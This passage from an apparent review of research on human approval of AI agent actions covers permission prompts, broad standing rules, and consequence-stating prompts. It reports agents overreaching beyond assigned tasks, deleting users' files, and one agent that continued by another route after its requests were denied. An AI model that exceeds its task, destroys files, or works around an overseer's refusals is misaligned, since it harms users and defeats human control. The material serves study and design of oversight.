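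The difference could also be due to what users are shown. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do and why, whereas a permission prompt may show a line of code. A user can easily object to "rewrite the login page from scratch" but may not see what is wrong with a long command that does the same thing.

The third explanation is that plans need changing more often than actions. If 39% of plans and 3% of actions need changing, a user who reads both equally carefully will produce these figures. This explanation is probably at least partly right, because the user's first request is seldom complete, and rejecting a plan may be a normal step in working out what to build. Rejecting a plan also removes unwanted actions before the agent can propose them, which lowers the rejection rate for the prompts that follow.

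To separate these explanations, a researcher could isolate the effect of format by showing some users a mistake in a plan and other users the same mistake, identically worded, in a permission prompt.

Approving a plan may also reduce attention to later actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites work by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The developer categorises an action by assuming that it belongs to the approved plan, which saves time but fails when the agent departs from the plan.

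### What software practitioners say they check

For Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, the question was how people who use coding agents decide about individual requests. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer to describe how they handled requests:

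- 48% said they read requests carefully.
- 34% said they skimmed them.
- 32% checked which file the request named.
- 25% focused on the command or title.
- 21% approved by default.

Checking only the file name or title fits Broadbent's pigeonholing. Approving by default is closer to filtering, though the overseer may still glance at each prompt.

About 77% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. By contrast, 98% were more willing to let an agent read files without changing them. Some 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never grant full administrative control.

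Much of this agrees with the rule that a check is worthwhile when the expected loss outweighs the effort of checking. Deleting a file can do more harm than reading one, unless the file is confidential. An isolated environment limits the damage an agent can do, and 82% were more willing to grant permission there. Several interviewees also said they paid less attention when working in one. One practitioner preferred to do justified deletions personally and kept backups so that mistakes could be undone.

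Time pressure and repetition also affected how closely people checked requests. A third of them said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. Another, who had three hours to deliver some code, said they would not read anything but would test the result and ship it if it worked.

These answers are self-reported and not entirely consistent. Only 48% said they read requests carefully, but 70% later said they paid close attention to permissions. Some may have meant that they watched for risky requests and skimmed the rest. The respondents were also volunteers from professional contacts and online communities, who may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users. The survey helps identify which features people look for, but it cannot show how often they would catch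 a dangerous command.

A denial can also be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between denying one action, such as opening a password file, and ruling out a whole approach, such as doing anything that needs the password, a difference that is lost when denials are simply counted.

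### Standing rules as filters set in advance

Many agents let the user approve a type of action once and stop receiving prompts for it. A programmer who is tired of approving Python commands might create a rule that allows any command beginning with "python". The software then approves matching commands, and the programmer never sees them. This is filtering in the strict sense, even if the programmer thought carefully before creating the rule.

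Anthropic's figures, for June 2026, show that such rules are common in Claude Code:

- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that can run any code. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent in practice.
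- 62% had either used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

If the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who created a rule created a very broad one. A rule that allows Python is broad because a Python script can delete a folder as well as add two numbers. Users may have meant to allow only the harmless scripts they were running that day, but the rule stays in force after circumstances change, just as an alarm that a control-room operator turns off during a repair can stay off after the repair is finished.

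The 97% approval rate may understate how readily users as a whole let actions through, because it covers only the prompts that people still see once standing rules are in place. Users who would have approved nearly everything may have switched prompts off, leaving more cautious users in the count. Rules that allow harmless commands should also leave a larger share of doubtful ones among the remaining prompts. Both effects would tend to lower the measured rate.

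Auto mode ignores the broadest rules so that its classifier can check the commands they would have let through. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter to run, still apply.

### Unrequested actions that people approved

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better protected if they set rules before an agent starts. The 113 participants did not have software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, such as adding a trip to a calendar and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participant had assigned. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach because they went beyond those tasks.

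One group had to allow or deny every action. For the second group, an AI model had decided in advance which actions to allow and which to refer to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions and three necessary ones. People in the third group set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

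| | Asked about every action | AI model chose what to ask | Participant set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All overreach that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules had the weakest protection, mainly because its members seldom used the rules to decide an action in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had explicitly approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. In the other two groups, a person had approved every overreach action that went ahead.

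The 67% approval rate covers only the prompts participants saw, and those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it. They might have denied those actions if asked, so leaving them out could have raised the approval rate. However, of all overreach actions, including those blocked by "never" rules, 60% went ahead, which is still well above 40%. Selection therefore cannot explain the whole difference, and the experiment does not show what explains the rest.

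Yan added more participants to the group with rules after the first round of recruitment, which weakened the randomisation. The result was similar among participants recruited in the first round. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the group with rules and the group that saw every action was still statistically reliable, but the difference between the group with rules and the group with the AI model no longer was.

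The experiment also provides the false-alarm rate that Anthropic's post lacks. People who saw every action denied 60% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a β of about 3.3. These values mean that people could tell the two kinds of action apart reasonably well but leaned towards approval. The figures are rough because they pool different people and actions.

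Participants seem to have read the prompts before responding. They took about eight seconds per prompt when they saw every action and about nine when they had set rules, long enough to read a short description such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". In the group with the AI model, seven of every ten prompts concerned overreach, and participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so they could have treated each prompt as a warning. They still approved nearly half of the overreach.

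Approving overreach was not always a mistake, because "overreach" meant an action outside the assigned task, and a participant might still have welcomed it. Among those who saw every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. However, in the group with rules, "ask" rules prompted participants 56 times about kinds of overreach that they had ruled out before the task, and they approved 24 of these actions.

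The study took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages, so long-term habituation can hardly explain the approvals. More likely, participants approved each action because it looked useful when it arrived, in the middle of a task they were trying to complete. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

The preference for "ask" contrasts with the broad "allow" rules in Claude Code. Yan's participants set their rules before seeing any prompts from the assistant, and then received about 11. A programmer who has already answered hundreds of prompts has a much stronger reason to stop them.

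### Reports of agents damaging files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an agent erasing a user's home directory. The rest described security flaws or demonstrations of how harm could occur. Among reports that indicated whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% involved at least partly permanent losses.

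The researchers judged that user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, the prompt contained too little information for a good decision. Some reports involved both.

These numbers suggest that switching prompts off in advance contributed to more of the reported cases than unclear prompts did. But the reports cannot show how risky either is, because people are much more likely to post about an agent that deletes their work than one that does not, and nobody knows how many sessions ran with automatic approval. The reports would also rarely include cases where a prompt led a user to deny a harmful action. An AI agent did much of the labelling, although the researchers reviewed its output.

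Users can't always tell what a command will do by reading the approval prompt carefully. Prompts typically show the command, but its effect on files may depend on something else. For instance, "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file setup.py contains, so the prompt doesn't show whether the command would delete anything. In signal detection terms, the prompt limits d′, the user's ability to distinguish harmful commands from safe ones, and warning the user to be careful could change only β, the user's threshold for rejecting a command.

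Some prompts also let the user approve more than the prompt shows. In one example, a coding agent requested permission to change a word in one file and offered an option to stop asking about the editing command it was using. Choosing that option would also approve later uses of the command on files the user had not yet considered.

### Prompts that state consequences

One remedy is to tell the user what an action will lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares invoices for an auditor. The user has told the agent to send only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which contains the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

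The researchers designed a prompt that shows the user's original instruction, the exact action and its combined effect, which is that the file built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The description of the effect links to the recorded events it is based on. The user still has to decide whether the action breaks the instruction.

They tested it on 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the pooled approval rates.

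| Prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | d′ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| The action, the instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 1.8 | 1.4 |

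Better information seems to have helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones, and also made them more willing to deny requests. Counting only the unsafe approvals would have hidden the second change, which blocked some legitimate work.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The consequence prompt contained the same facts as the log but reorganised them. After adjustment, its users approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than users of the log (95% interval, 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more), so the benefit of reorganising the facts is uncertain. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, both groups approved 7 of 30.

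The consequence prompt also took twice as long to answer as the short description. For 50 prompts, that is 28 minutes of reading instead of 14. People might accept this when half of the requests are unsafe, as in the experiment, but would probably start skimming if nearly all were safe. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk in that case, and suggest varying the share of unsafe requests in future studies.

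The statements in the experiment were always correct. In a separate test, the software that would generate them detected 107 of 120 violations. Users who had learned to trust the statements could be worse off when one left something out, so the researchers also recommend testing whether people notice wrong or incomplete statements.

Zhong and colleagues propose showing people a command's effects after it has run but before they become permanent. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area, where the agent can inspect and undo them. At the end of the task, the user sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted and decides whether to keep the result. The user still gets a prompt when the agent tries to read something sensitive, such as a password, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

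In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user had not yet decided whether to accept the changes. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual arrangement (99%) and interrupted the user less. These tests show that harmful changes can remain reversible until the end. They do not show that a tired person would spot one bad deletion in a long list of good changes.

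Other proposals are still untested. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it cannot. They also warn against software that learns a user's preferences from repeated approvals, because the user may have approved those actions out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. Yan suggests showing people, before they choose "ask", which actions would trigger prompts. The software could also propose narrow rules, such as allowing messages to one person while still asking about new recipients.

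Mitchell and colleagues propose asking reviewers at important moments what assumption their approval rests on, and grouping related actions so that reviewers can judge them together. They also suggest recording whether people spend longer on complicated requests, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays. If an employer also had someone check a random sample of denied actions, it could estimate how often reviewers denied harmless ones. It could then tell whether reviewers had become worse at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones (a fall in d′) or had become more or less willing to approve actions in general (a change of criterion).
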